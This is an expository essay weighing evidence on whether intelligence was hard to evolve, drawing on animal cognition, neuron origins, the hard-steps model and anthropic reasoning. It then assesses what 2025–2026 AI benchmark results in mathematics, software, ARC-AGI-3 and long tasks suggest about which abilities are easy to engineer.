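Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. The best-known example of these birds' ability is Betty, a crow who bent a wire into a hook. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath of Lund University taught five ravens to open a box with a particular tool, took the box away, and offered them a tray of objects. The ravens usually chose the tool and kept it, even when they had to wait until the next day for the box. Critics replied that the ravens might have valued the tool because it had earned them food before, not because they were planning ahead. Both sides accept that the ravens learned quickly and could wait for a reward.

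Some birds are also intelligent, but their brains are built differently from those of mammals. Crows and parrots have about twice as many neurons as a primate with a brain of the same mass, and these neurons mostly sit in clusters instead of the layered sheets of a mammal's cortex. In 2025 a Spanish team reported that similar sensory circuits in birds and mammals develop from different cells, at different times and places in the embryo. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals probably did not have those circuits.

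Elephants are closer relatives, and last shared an ancestor with us about 100 million years ago. In 2006, researchers at the Bronx Zoo painted a mark on the heads of three elephants where they could see it only in a mirror, and one repeatedly touched the mark. In a 2011 study, a young elephant named Kandula rolled a large cube under some branches and stood on it to reach food, without first trying and failing. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants with the great apes for tool use, number sense and empathy.

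Most of these experiments involved only a few animals, and a single success doesn't show that an ability is typical of the species. The evidence is stronger that complex learning, memory and tool use evolved in lineages that separated long before any of them had a large brain. These lineages are not our ancestors, so the observer selection effect did not guarantee that we would find clever animals in them.

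Shulman and Bostrom use this evidence to rule out some ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Before anyone had studied octopuses and crows, we could have thought the main barrier was getting from a worm's behaviour to a crow's. Several lineages crossed that gap, so it can't have been extremely hard. This should lower our overall confidence that intelligence was hard to evolve.

An animal's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to other kinds of tasks. Chess programs beat every human player, but programmers could not easily adapt them to do anything else. If octopus or crow brains have a similar limit, evolution may have found them easily without getting closer to a human mind. We do not know whether they have this limit.

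Octopuses also have little time to learn and no parents to teach them. Most live only a year or two, and the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch. An octopus that lived longer and raised its young might achieve much more with the same brain.

### Did neurons evolve more than once?

The intelligent lineages may all have depended on the same lucky event. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the lineages' common ancestor already had a nervous system, which in 2012 they took to have evolved only once. The repeated evolution of intelligence after that therefore doesn't show whether neurons were extraordinarily difficult to evolve.

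Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim with rows of beating hairs, are the main reason to doubt that neurons evolved only once. In 2014 a team led by Leonid Moroz published the genome of one species. It lacks many of the genes other animals use to make and detect common chemical messengers such as serotonin, and Moroz argued that comb jellies had evolved neurons independently. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues examined a young comb jelly under an electron microscope and found that neurons in its nerve net were fused into one continuous network. In other animals, neurons are separate cells that communicate across synapses.

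The argument also depends on the order in which the animal groups separated. Sponges have no neurons. If comb jellies branched off before sponges did, either neurons evolved twice or sponges lost them. If sponges branched off first, neurons could have evolved just once, after that split. A 2023 comparison of gene arrangements on chromosomes put comb jellies first. In late 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published a large reanalysis of gene sequences that favoured sponges. Biologists have not settled which group branched off first, and neurons could have evolved twice in either case.

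If neurons evolved a second time, in comb jellies, that would be good evidence that early animals could evolve them easily, because our existence required only one origin. It would not show that neurons are easy for life in general to evolve, since comb jellies and our own ancestors already shared many of the proteins that neurons use. It would also be little evidence about brains, which comb jellies lack. Without a second origin, we can't tell whether neurons were easy or extremely hard to evolve.

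### Reasons to think the human step was easy

Human intelligence may have required little more than enlarging a primate brain. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group in Brazil counted the neurons in four human brains and found an average of about 86 billion, close to what they expected for a primate brain of that size. Primates already had an efficient layout, in which neurons stay small as their number increases. The group estimated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

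Some parts of the brain grew more than others. A 2018 scanning study found that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, takes up about 1.2 times as large a share of the cortex in humans as in chimpanzees. That change is modest compared with the overall growth, which left our brains about three times the size of theirs.

Our line split from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, or roughly 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Tripling brain size over that period takes an average increase of only about 0.0005 per cent per generation. Breeders change traits far faster than this through selection, so larger brains were probably not hard for evolution to find. The human line is therefore less likely to have needed many new inventions, though it may still have needed one improbable rewiring.

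Culture may explain much of the difference between us and other apes. Most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies, but people pass on a large part of their knowledge, so improvements accumulate far faster than genes can change. People with skulls much like ours lived about 300,000 years ago, while farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Changes in the brain probably don't explain most of the progress since then.

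A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues supports this view. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause. The children did much better at social learning, such as copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated. But being tested by a human probably helped the children, and they had already begun to learn a language.

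Other animals have part of what culture requires. In a 2024 study by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, none of 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia worked out in three months how to get peanuts from a machine. After the team taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill. Another team got a similar result with bumblebees and a two-step puzzle box. The ability to copy a skill that an animal could not have invented itself seems easier to evolve than biologists had thought. Neither species went on to make a series of improvements in these experiments, each building on the last, as people routinely do.

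### Reasons to think it was hard

Only one lineage has produced human-level reasoning. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver argues that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution, using separated landmasses as natural experiments. Australia, New Zealand, Madagascar and South America each had tens of millions of years of largely independent evolution, and none produced human-like intelligence. He also warns against drawing a trend from our own ancestry, since elephants could trace a steady increase in nose length through theirs and conclude that evolution tends towards trunks.

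Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species with technology may prevent others from arising, so our being the only one proves little. People have contributed to many extinctions and occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. But no people lived in Australia until roughly 50,000 years ago, so they could not have prevented one from arising there before then.

Lineweaver's test is strong evidence that human-like intelligence doesn't evolve quickly, but it can't distinguish slow, reliable evolution from a freak event. Suppose, as a rough guess, that five landmasses were isolated for 50 million years each, or 250 million years in total. If human-like intelligence arose on average once every 80 million years on each, the chance of seeing no examples would be about 4 per cent. If it arose once every 500 million years, the chance would be 61 per cent. At that slower rate, five landmasses would still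 produce about ten such species in the next billion years.

Mills and colleagues question whether humans are as unusual as we assume. Other species use tools, solve problems and follow another animal's gaze, so the difference may be one of degree. Human-like intelligence may also have evolved several times among our extinct relatives before our species drove them out. Mills and colleagues add that an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no trace we could recognise. The possibility of a lost civilisation can't support any estimate. Extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals inherited large brains from an ancestor they shared with us, so they are not fully independent examples.

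Language is the most specific candidate for a hard step. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, compare it with the genetic code. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so both have to appear together, along with feedback that keeps them matched. Genes specify the machinery that reads them, and a new word helps only if listeners understand it. They model this mathematically as a coordination game and argue that only a narrow range of starting points leads to full symbolic language, while most populations would settle into stable but simpler signalling.

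They present this as a conjecture. The comparison may also exaggerate the difficulty, because animals can respond to one another's calls before they have symbols. Vervet monkeys make different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and other vervets respond appropriately to each. A species could start from such calls and add a few at a time.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made a similar argument about culture in 1996. The ability to copy complex skills takes substantial biological resources, and the first animal to have it gains little if its neighbours know nothing worth copying. The ability may therefore rarely become common, even though it spreads easily once it is.

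Human-level intelligence may also be rare because its benefits seldom outweigh its drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom point out that better brains use more energy and take longer to mature. Animals that die young have little time to make up for these drawbacks through learning. A suitable design could therefore be easy for evolution to find and still rarely spread. This resembles the engineers' problem of demand, and would matter little to someone deliberately trying to build intelligence.

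### The hard-steps model

Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival shows that intelligence was unlikely to evolve. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for a total of about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason for the pace of evolution to be linked to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about that long to evolve. If it typically took much less time, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it typically takes much longer, so most planets never produce intelligent observers.

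In the model built on this argument, evolution has to pass a few hard steps in order, each with a small, roughly constant chance of happening in any million years. The chance that a single step has happened by time *t* is proportional to *t*, and the chance that *n* steps have all happened in order is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among the rare planets that complete every step, the *m*th happens on average at

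*tₘ* = *m* × *T* / (*n* + 1)

where *T* is the total time the planet remains habitable. The steps are therefore spread evenly on average, however much they differ in difficulty.

Carter originally proposed one or two hard steps, including the "final breakthrough in cerebral development". Later models of Earth's climate shortened the time available to about 5.5 billion years, which puts our arrival about 80 per cent of the way through. The last of four hard steps would, on average, come at that point. Carter later revised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*

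The same reasoning limits the number of hard steps. If success requires n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish within the first 80 per cent of the available time is 0.8ⁿ. That is 41 per cent for four steps, 21 per cent for seven and about 1 per cent for twenty. Large-scale luck cannot have sped up every stage of evolution, because hundreds of hard steps would almost never leave a billion years to spare.

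Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred since our line split from that of chimpanzees. Suppose there were five hard steps in all and the last produced humans. The other four could have occurred at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that one of them occurred in the last 6 million years is about 4 × 6 / 4,500, or 0.5 per cent. The inference fits the evidence from brains.

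### The 2025 reassessment

Mills and colleagues dispute the assumption that nothing delayed human evolution. Earth's air had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of the planet's history. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, based on the highest permanent settlements, and that open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere reached those levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, though less of it.

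Our arrival no longer looks late if we count from that point. Estimates for the end of complex life on land range from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now, so the period suitable for people lasts about 1.4 to 2.3 billion years. We appeared between 17 and 29 per cent of the way through it.

This also weakens timing as evidence about the human step in particular. One hypothesis is that human-like intelligence takes 400 million years on average once conditions allow it. Another is that the step is so hard that, on the few planets where it happens at all, it is equally likely to come at any time in the window. Arrival after 400 million years fits the first hypothesis only 1.3 to 2.1 times better than the second. If intelligence typically took 10 million years, the chance of waiting 400 million would be negligible. The date therefore rules out very easy evolution but provides almost no evidence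 about how hard the step was beyond that.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, only to have offered an alternative that geologists can test. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays and builds them into the model. If the earlier steps are followed by periods totalling *D* during which no further step can happen, the last of *n* steps comes on average at

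*tₙ* = (*n* × *T* + *D*) / (*n* + 1)

The best fit falls from 4 steps to about 2.7 when *T* is 5.7 billion years, *D* is 1.5 billion years and humans arrive at 80 per cent of *T*. Watson suggests that the earlier steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells, and that the last was the arrival of humans.

The fit does not show that the human step was hard. The formula gives a number of steps, and Watson counts the emergence of humans as one of them by definition. He argues separately that, as far as he can see, a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, but none did before humans. That is consistent with an improbable step, but also with an ability whose benefits seldom outweighed its drawbacks.

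The two models predict different atmospheres on other planets. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life should be very rare. If there were no hard steps, many long-lived planets with life should have such atmospheres. Telescopes may settle that question in the coming decades, but we could not infer from oxygen on a distant planet whether any life there could reason.

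### Reasoning from our own existence

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, a smooth series of improvements leads to them, and human-level minds evolve on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are scarce, no smooth series of improvements leads to them, and human-level minds evolve on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Philosophers disagree about how our own existence should affect the choice between these scenarios, and the two leading rules for such reasoning give opposite answers.

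Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from the observers in some suitable group, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption is an additional rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate both with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you wake up in one of the rooms.

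With self-sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. You had a 100 per cent chance of being in one of the first ten rooms on heads but a 1 per cent chance on tails, so finding yourself in one makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. If you add self-indication, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it produces 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number then brings the odds back to even.

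The same reasoning applies when the two scenarios replace the coin's two outcomes. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence leaves the odds unchanged, and we have to rely on evidence such as octopus intelligence and the dates of evolutionary events. Self-indication multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that scenario produces that many times as many observers like us. Even if the biological evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely, Non-hard Intelligence would still be overwhelmingly more probable.

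| Evidence | Self-sampling alone | With self-indication added |
|---|---|---|
| We exist | No change | Favours Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Octopuses, crows and elephants are clever | Counts against a hard step between worms and crows | Agrees, but is hardly needed |
| Intelligence took 4.5 billion years | Rules out very easy evolution | Favours moderate difficulty |
| We see no aliens | Intelligence may be rare, or something may stop it spreading | Strongly favours something that stops it spreading |

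Self-indication would rescue the evolutionary argument for AI, but it has serious drawbacks. Someone using it could settle a question about biology with almost no evidence from animals. It would also make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist if we gave that possibility any chance at all. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the related "Presumptuous Philosopher" problem, in which a thinker strongly prefers whichever theory predicts the most people in the universe.

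Self-sampling has its own weakness, because the answer can depend on who belongs to the reference class. Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that combines the two ideas by multiplying the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you would be that person among all observers. In Non-hard Intelligence, such a person is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to exist, but the chance of being that person among so many observers is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. The two factors cancel, so the rule gives the same answer as self-sampling.

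The cancellation works only if the universe is large enough to contain observers in both scenarios. The part we can see has roughly 10²² stars or more, so if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, we would almost certainly find none there. The extreme form of Hard Intelligence is therefore plausible only if the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. A milder version, in which intelligence evolves on one in 10¹⁵ planets, doesn't require a universe that large and would still make intelligence exceptionally hard to evolve.

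Some scientists reject Carter's claim that a fact we were bound to observe can't count as evidence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), which concerns the origin of life, raises what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. If we gave probability 1 to everything we already know, no familiar fact could ever support a theory. Physicists had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, yet they rightly counted it as evidence for his theory. The objection is fair as a general point, but astronomers could have observed a different orbit for Mercury, whereas we could not have observed our own absence.

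A reader who prefers self-sampling can still learn from the animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start with a 50 per cent chance that intelligence was not hard to evolve. We divide the rest equally among a hard step before the first neurons, one between worms and crows, and one between crows and humans. The clever animals nearly rule out a hard step between worms and crows. This raises the chance that intelligence was not hard to about 60 per cent and leaves about 20 per cent for each of the other two possibilities.

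Engineers can probably skip the early step, as Shulman suggests in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* That leaves a 20 per cent chance that they have to repeat a very hard step. That chance would be higher for anyone who thinks that neurons do something chips can't easily copy, or that language was a bigger obstacle than any evolutionary step between worms and crows.

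## What do today's AI systems show about which abilities are easy to engineer?

In July 2025 the best AI model could solve three of the 48 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in a corrected version. Engineers have had less success building systems that learn from little data, keep what they learn and finish long jobs reliably, though these abilities are improving too. The abilities that came quickly are mostly ones that people have written about at length and whose results a computer can check. Engineers may therefore have borrowed some of them from human brains instead of developing them independently.

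### Mathematics and software

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems specially for the test, and its organisers keep nearly all of them private. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Each has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula, which a program checks. The model can run its own code while it works and does not have to supply a proof.

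The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 6.25 per cent on launch day, according to Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Later OpenAI models scored 13 per cent (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and then 38 per cent (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 100 per cent in a run that began on 29 September 2026, according to LLM Reference, a site that compiles Epoch's results.

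In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the test's original 50 problems and removed seven. Even if a perfect solver had failed all 19, it would have scored 62 per cent on the old set, so the faults explain little of the rise. A bigger concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the problems that Epoch had withheld and 25 per cent of those OpenAI could see, the reverse of what we would expect from a leak. The samples are too small to support a stronger conclusion.

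Open problems are a harder test because there is no answer to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult unsolved problems from the list associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave each of five models $300 of computing per problem. A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

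In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, three of which it later withdrew. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours of computing on average, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. It therefore solved at most one in five or six of the problems it attempted. The two rates are not comparable, since the models and problems differ, but both are far higher than anyone could have reported in 2024.

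An AI system can find a proof without explaining it well to people. In September the company announced a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. They also said that human researchers had been close to a solution.

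Software has followed a similar course. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on programming and related tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists that length as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports Google's claim that its Gemini 4 Argon helped to separate part of the Chrome browser's code from a 6-million-line folder, doing months of work in weeks. Nobody outside Google has checked that time saving.

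Mathematics and programming both give quick, exact feedback. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without a person marking them. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years earlier an OpenAI model scored 55 per cent on primary-school sums, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60.

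### Learning an unfamiliar game

An AI system could be good at mathematics because it has read a great deal of it. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how quickly a system learns a task it has never met. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols and relied only on ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

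The score depends on how many moves an agent makes compared with people playing for the first time, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. At launch, the rule squared the ratio of human to agent moves, so an agent that won a level with ten times as many moves as the human baseline got 1 per cent for it.

People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. This setup is the fairest for comparing models. On a second setup, which also preserved its internal reasoning from move to move, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent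 of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play.

The result is strong evidence that a machine can quickly learn the rules of a small world, but it is less certain how far this extends beyond such worlds. The foundation found signs that developers had trained models, on purpose or by accident, on many puzzles resembling its first two tests. For example, a Google model used the right number code for the colours although nobody had told it what the numbers meant. Developers may also have trained models on similar games, since many of the games are public. The games also wait for the player to act, so an agent can think for as long as it likes, while a squirrel on a branch has limited time to decide.

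### Learning from little data

A 13-year-old has taken in roughly 100 million words, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training models on child-sized amounts of language. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, something like 100,000 times as much. Part of this gap is unnecessary, since the best entries in the first contest, in 2023, did better on its language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. But those tests mostly covered grammar and simple inference, and no model trained on so little text can do what a 13-year-old does with language.

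Yann LeCun, who worked on convolutional networks in the 1980s and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, disputes the claim that children learn from little data, because it leaves out what they see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes per second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than all the text a large model reads. He argues that language models have too little of the kind of data that matters.

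Most of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, though, because one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind get almost none of this visual input and still learn to talk and reason. Whichever count we use, people learn language from far fewer words than machines do.

The puzzle games complicate this picture because Astra needed fewer moves than most people. A system that took an enormous amount of data to build can learn quickly once built. The same is true of a human adult, who brings an evolved brain and twenty years of experience to a puzzle. So the remaining gap is mainly in making a competent learner, and it matters most where data is scarce, as in handling objects.

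### Keeping what is learned

Developers usually fix a model's parameters when they release it. The model can use information in the current conversation, but it starts the next one with the same parameters. Developers could in principle keep updating them, but a network trained on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. People can learn a colleague's habits and remember them months later without forgetting how to drive.

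Memory makes a surprising difference even within one task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so that it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With the same parameters, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

For longer periods, developers let models write notes. Astra can keep notes during a long programming job and search its earlier work, because repeated summaries had lost details such as why a fix failed. Models can also use notes written by other models. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes how a smaller Google model scored 96.4 on the public games after reading manuals written by a GPT-5.6 agent. This is a crude form of culture, which may explain much of the difference between people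 and other apes. But the manuals covered those same games, so the experiment tested how well models pass on lessons more than how well they learn them.

A manual is also a poor substitute for practice. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle can eventually do it without thinking, but a model has to reread its notes each time, and the notes can hold only what someone can put into words. None of these tests measures whether a system gets better at a job over several months, which an employer would want to know.

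### Finishing long jobs

Long tasks are hard partly because small failures accumulate. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and no one corrects mistakes, a 100-step job succeeds 37 per cent of the time. To finish a 500-step job half the time, a system must get each step right 99.86 per cent of the time. Cells have the same problem when they copy DNA, and they manage it by correcting errors as they go. An AI agent can do the same when it can tell that something has gone wrong, as when a program won't run.

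By OpenAI's own figures, Astra's results are uneven. It scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of extended jobs at a computer's command line, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. On long tasks at an ordinary computer screen, it scored 72.6 per cent, with credit for partial success. The leading model on the Vals Index scored 68.9 per cent in October. The index weights tests of finance, law, coding and other work by each sector's share of the American economy.

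The systems with these scores can do at least some of the work, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 18.1 per cent on AutomationBench. On a new OpenAI test of everyday jobs such as budgeting and planning meals, the score rose from 49.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, to 80 per cent for Astra, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. OpenAI began with national surveys of how people spend their time, which is close to the fair sample that critics of Moravec's paradox have asked for. It then left out activities AI could not help with, such as eating and sleeping, and asked ChatGPT users what they wanted help with. This selection makes the test useful for product development but a poor guide to what is hard for machines.

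### Scoring Erdil's forecast

In December 2024 Erdil used his account of Moravec's paradox to forecast the order in which machines would take over different kinds of work, without giving dates. He expected them to take over work that is recent in evolutionary terms and has plenty of training data before work that relies heavily on perception and dexterity.

| Work | Forecast | Evidence by autumn 2026 | Score |
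|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early | Models settle some open problems | Right |
| Reasoning in scientific research | Early | Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro | Partly right |
| Software engineering | Early | Models complete many tasks that take people hours | Right about the order; engineers still have jobs |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | In a 2025 blind test, 97% of listeners could not tell AI songs from human ones | Right for music, less clear for novels |
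| Parts of senior management | Early | No good measure | Undecided |
| Car mechanics | Late | No robot does the job, and general models plan repairs badly | Right so far |
| Plumbers | Late | No robot does the job | Right so far |
| Surgeons | Late | A robot did one stage of an operation on pig organs | Right so far |

Mechanics are the most informative case because part of their job is purely handling information. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* describes a test with no manual work, in which models had to identify a car's exact variant from its vehicle identification number and the open web. The best general model identified 4 of 20 cars, and Partly's specialised model identified 19. Only 17 per cent of the best general model's suggestions for a repair plan matched work that the workshop later added. Partly designed the test and sells the winning model.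 The general models' weakness probably has more to do with unpublished parts data than with evolution.

Erdil's predicted order has held up, and he was right that synthetic data would help overcome the shortage of examples in mathematics. But he deserves only moderate credit, because chatbots were already writing useful code and robots were still dropping things when he wrote, so simple extrapolation would have given much the same list. The forecast is also a weak test of his theory, because a rival theory based only on data and checkable answers predicts the same order.

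The two theories make different predictions about old skills with plenty of data and recent skills with little. Object recognition is a very old skill, yet machines matched people at it by 2015, once they had labelled photographs, which favours the rival theory. Senior management would be a good test of the opposite case. It is a recent skill and the best managers are far better than the average, so Erdil's theory predicts early automation. But its results take years to appear and are hard to attribute, so the rival theory predicts late automation. If robots learn plumbing before software can run a company, the shortage of feedback will look like the better explanation.

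### Borrowed abilities

All the leading AI systems begin by learning to predict human text. People with evolved brains wrote that text, and many of its sentences record the steps they took to solve a problem. A network trained on enough of these sentences can learn the steps without having to discover them. Its success therefore shows that engineers can copy the ability from people, but not that they could have found it themselves.

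Biologists who build cells also depend on borrowed parts. SpudCell makes its proteins with ribosomes taken from bacteria, and xenobots are made of frog cells. Today's AI has low "closure" in ideas, to use a term from work on self-copying machines, because it gets much of its thinking from outside. This borrowing may also explain part of Moravec's paradox. Models could be good at reasoning because text is full of it, regardless of when reasoning evolved.

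AI systems differ in how much they borrow from people. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and surpassed the best existing programs. So some abilities need no human examples, although AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules and a perfect measure of winning. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained on ordinary text and rewarded it for correct answers, without giving it examples of human reasoning at that stage. Its score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. The model learned to work step by step through trial and error, but it had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics.

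New proofs weaken the objection but don't remove it. No model could have copied the Navier–Stokes solution, because nobody had written it down, but the methods behind it drew on generations of mathematics. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, remains tied to the model's knowledge and works only where the model has extensive knowledge of the field and can check its answers exactly. Its paper came out before Astra learned the puzzle games, which have no literature to learn from.

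Like machines, people get many of their abilities from human culture. A child who grew up without language would not prove theorems. If we discount everything a machine got from human culture, we should also discount what each person got from it. But humans as a species produced language and mathematics without anyone to copy, and no artificial system has yet done anything similar.

One direct test is to train a system only on text written before some discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping at 1911 and looking for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A stricter test would leave out human text altogether. How much a system depends on human text matters a great deal for judging whether intelligence is easy to find, but hardly at all for predicting when machines will do a job, because engineers can use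 the text that already exists.

### Three readings of the evidence

The boldest interpretation is that intelligence has turned out to be easy to engineer. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that Jensen Huang of NVIDIA posted "AGI has arrived" (artificial general intelligence) on the day of Astra's release. Huang has a commercial interest because NVIDIA sells AI chips, and OpenAI itself made no such claim. The best evidence for his view is how quickly AI systems master new tests. The first ARC test lasted from 2019 to 2024, the second less than two years, and the third about six months on the more generous setup.

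This reading would be weaker if models always began near zero on a series of new tests and caught up only after developers trained them on similar material. It would also be weaker if several more years of heavy investment brought little improvement in retaining skills or in work that gives no quick feedback. A system that learned without human text and stayed far below people would be stronger evidence against it, because that would mean the hard part had come from the text.

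Others think the hardest part of intelligence to engineer is the part we share with animals, and that engineers have not built it yet. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there". In his view, a language model imitates what people say, while a squirrel has goals and keeps learning from what happens to it. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted LeCun calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants machines that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next.

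The neuroscientist Anthony Zador puts more weight on inheritance. He argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that genes specify the wiring behind much of an animal's competence, which is why a squirrel can jump between trees within months of birth. In 2023 he, LeCun and other colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match the skills of a living one, such as a beaver's ability to build a dam.

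These three researchers agree more on what is missing than on how to supply it. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) warns against building researchers' own knowledge into machines, while Zador thinks a good deal of structure has to be there from the start. If Sutton is right, a machine that learns continually from experience should match a squirrel's ability without anyone designing its instincts.

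AI systems' research mathematics counts against the strongest version of the view, which says that little can be built until the abilities people share with animals are in place. Its supporters can reply that the systems learned their higher abilities from people who already had the animal ones, so how much the mathematics proves depends on how much the systems took from people. Stronger evidence against the view would be a system, trained mainly on text and checkable problems, that learned an unfamiliar physical job in a few hours and still knew it months later. The view would gain support if large models stayed poor at such jobs after many times as much experience as a person gets.

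The remaining possibility is that there is no single ability for engineers to find. Narayanan writes that "there may not even be one general skill called reasoning", and suspects that progress depends on whether a field offers quick feedback and enough recorded knowledge. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick calls today's systems "jagged AGI", superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Astra's scores of 97.6 per cent in mathematics and 41.4 on AutomationBench fit that description, but the two tests have no common scale, so the gap may reflect how difficult each test is as much as what Astra can do.

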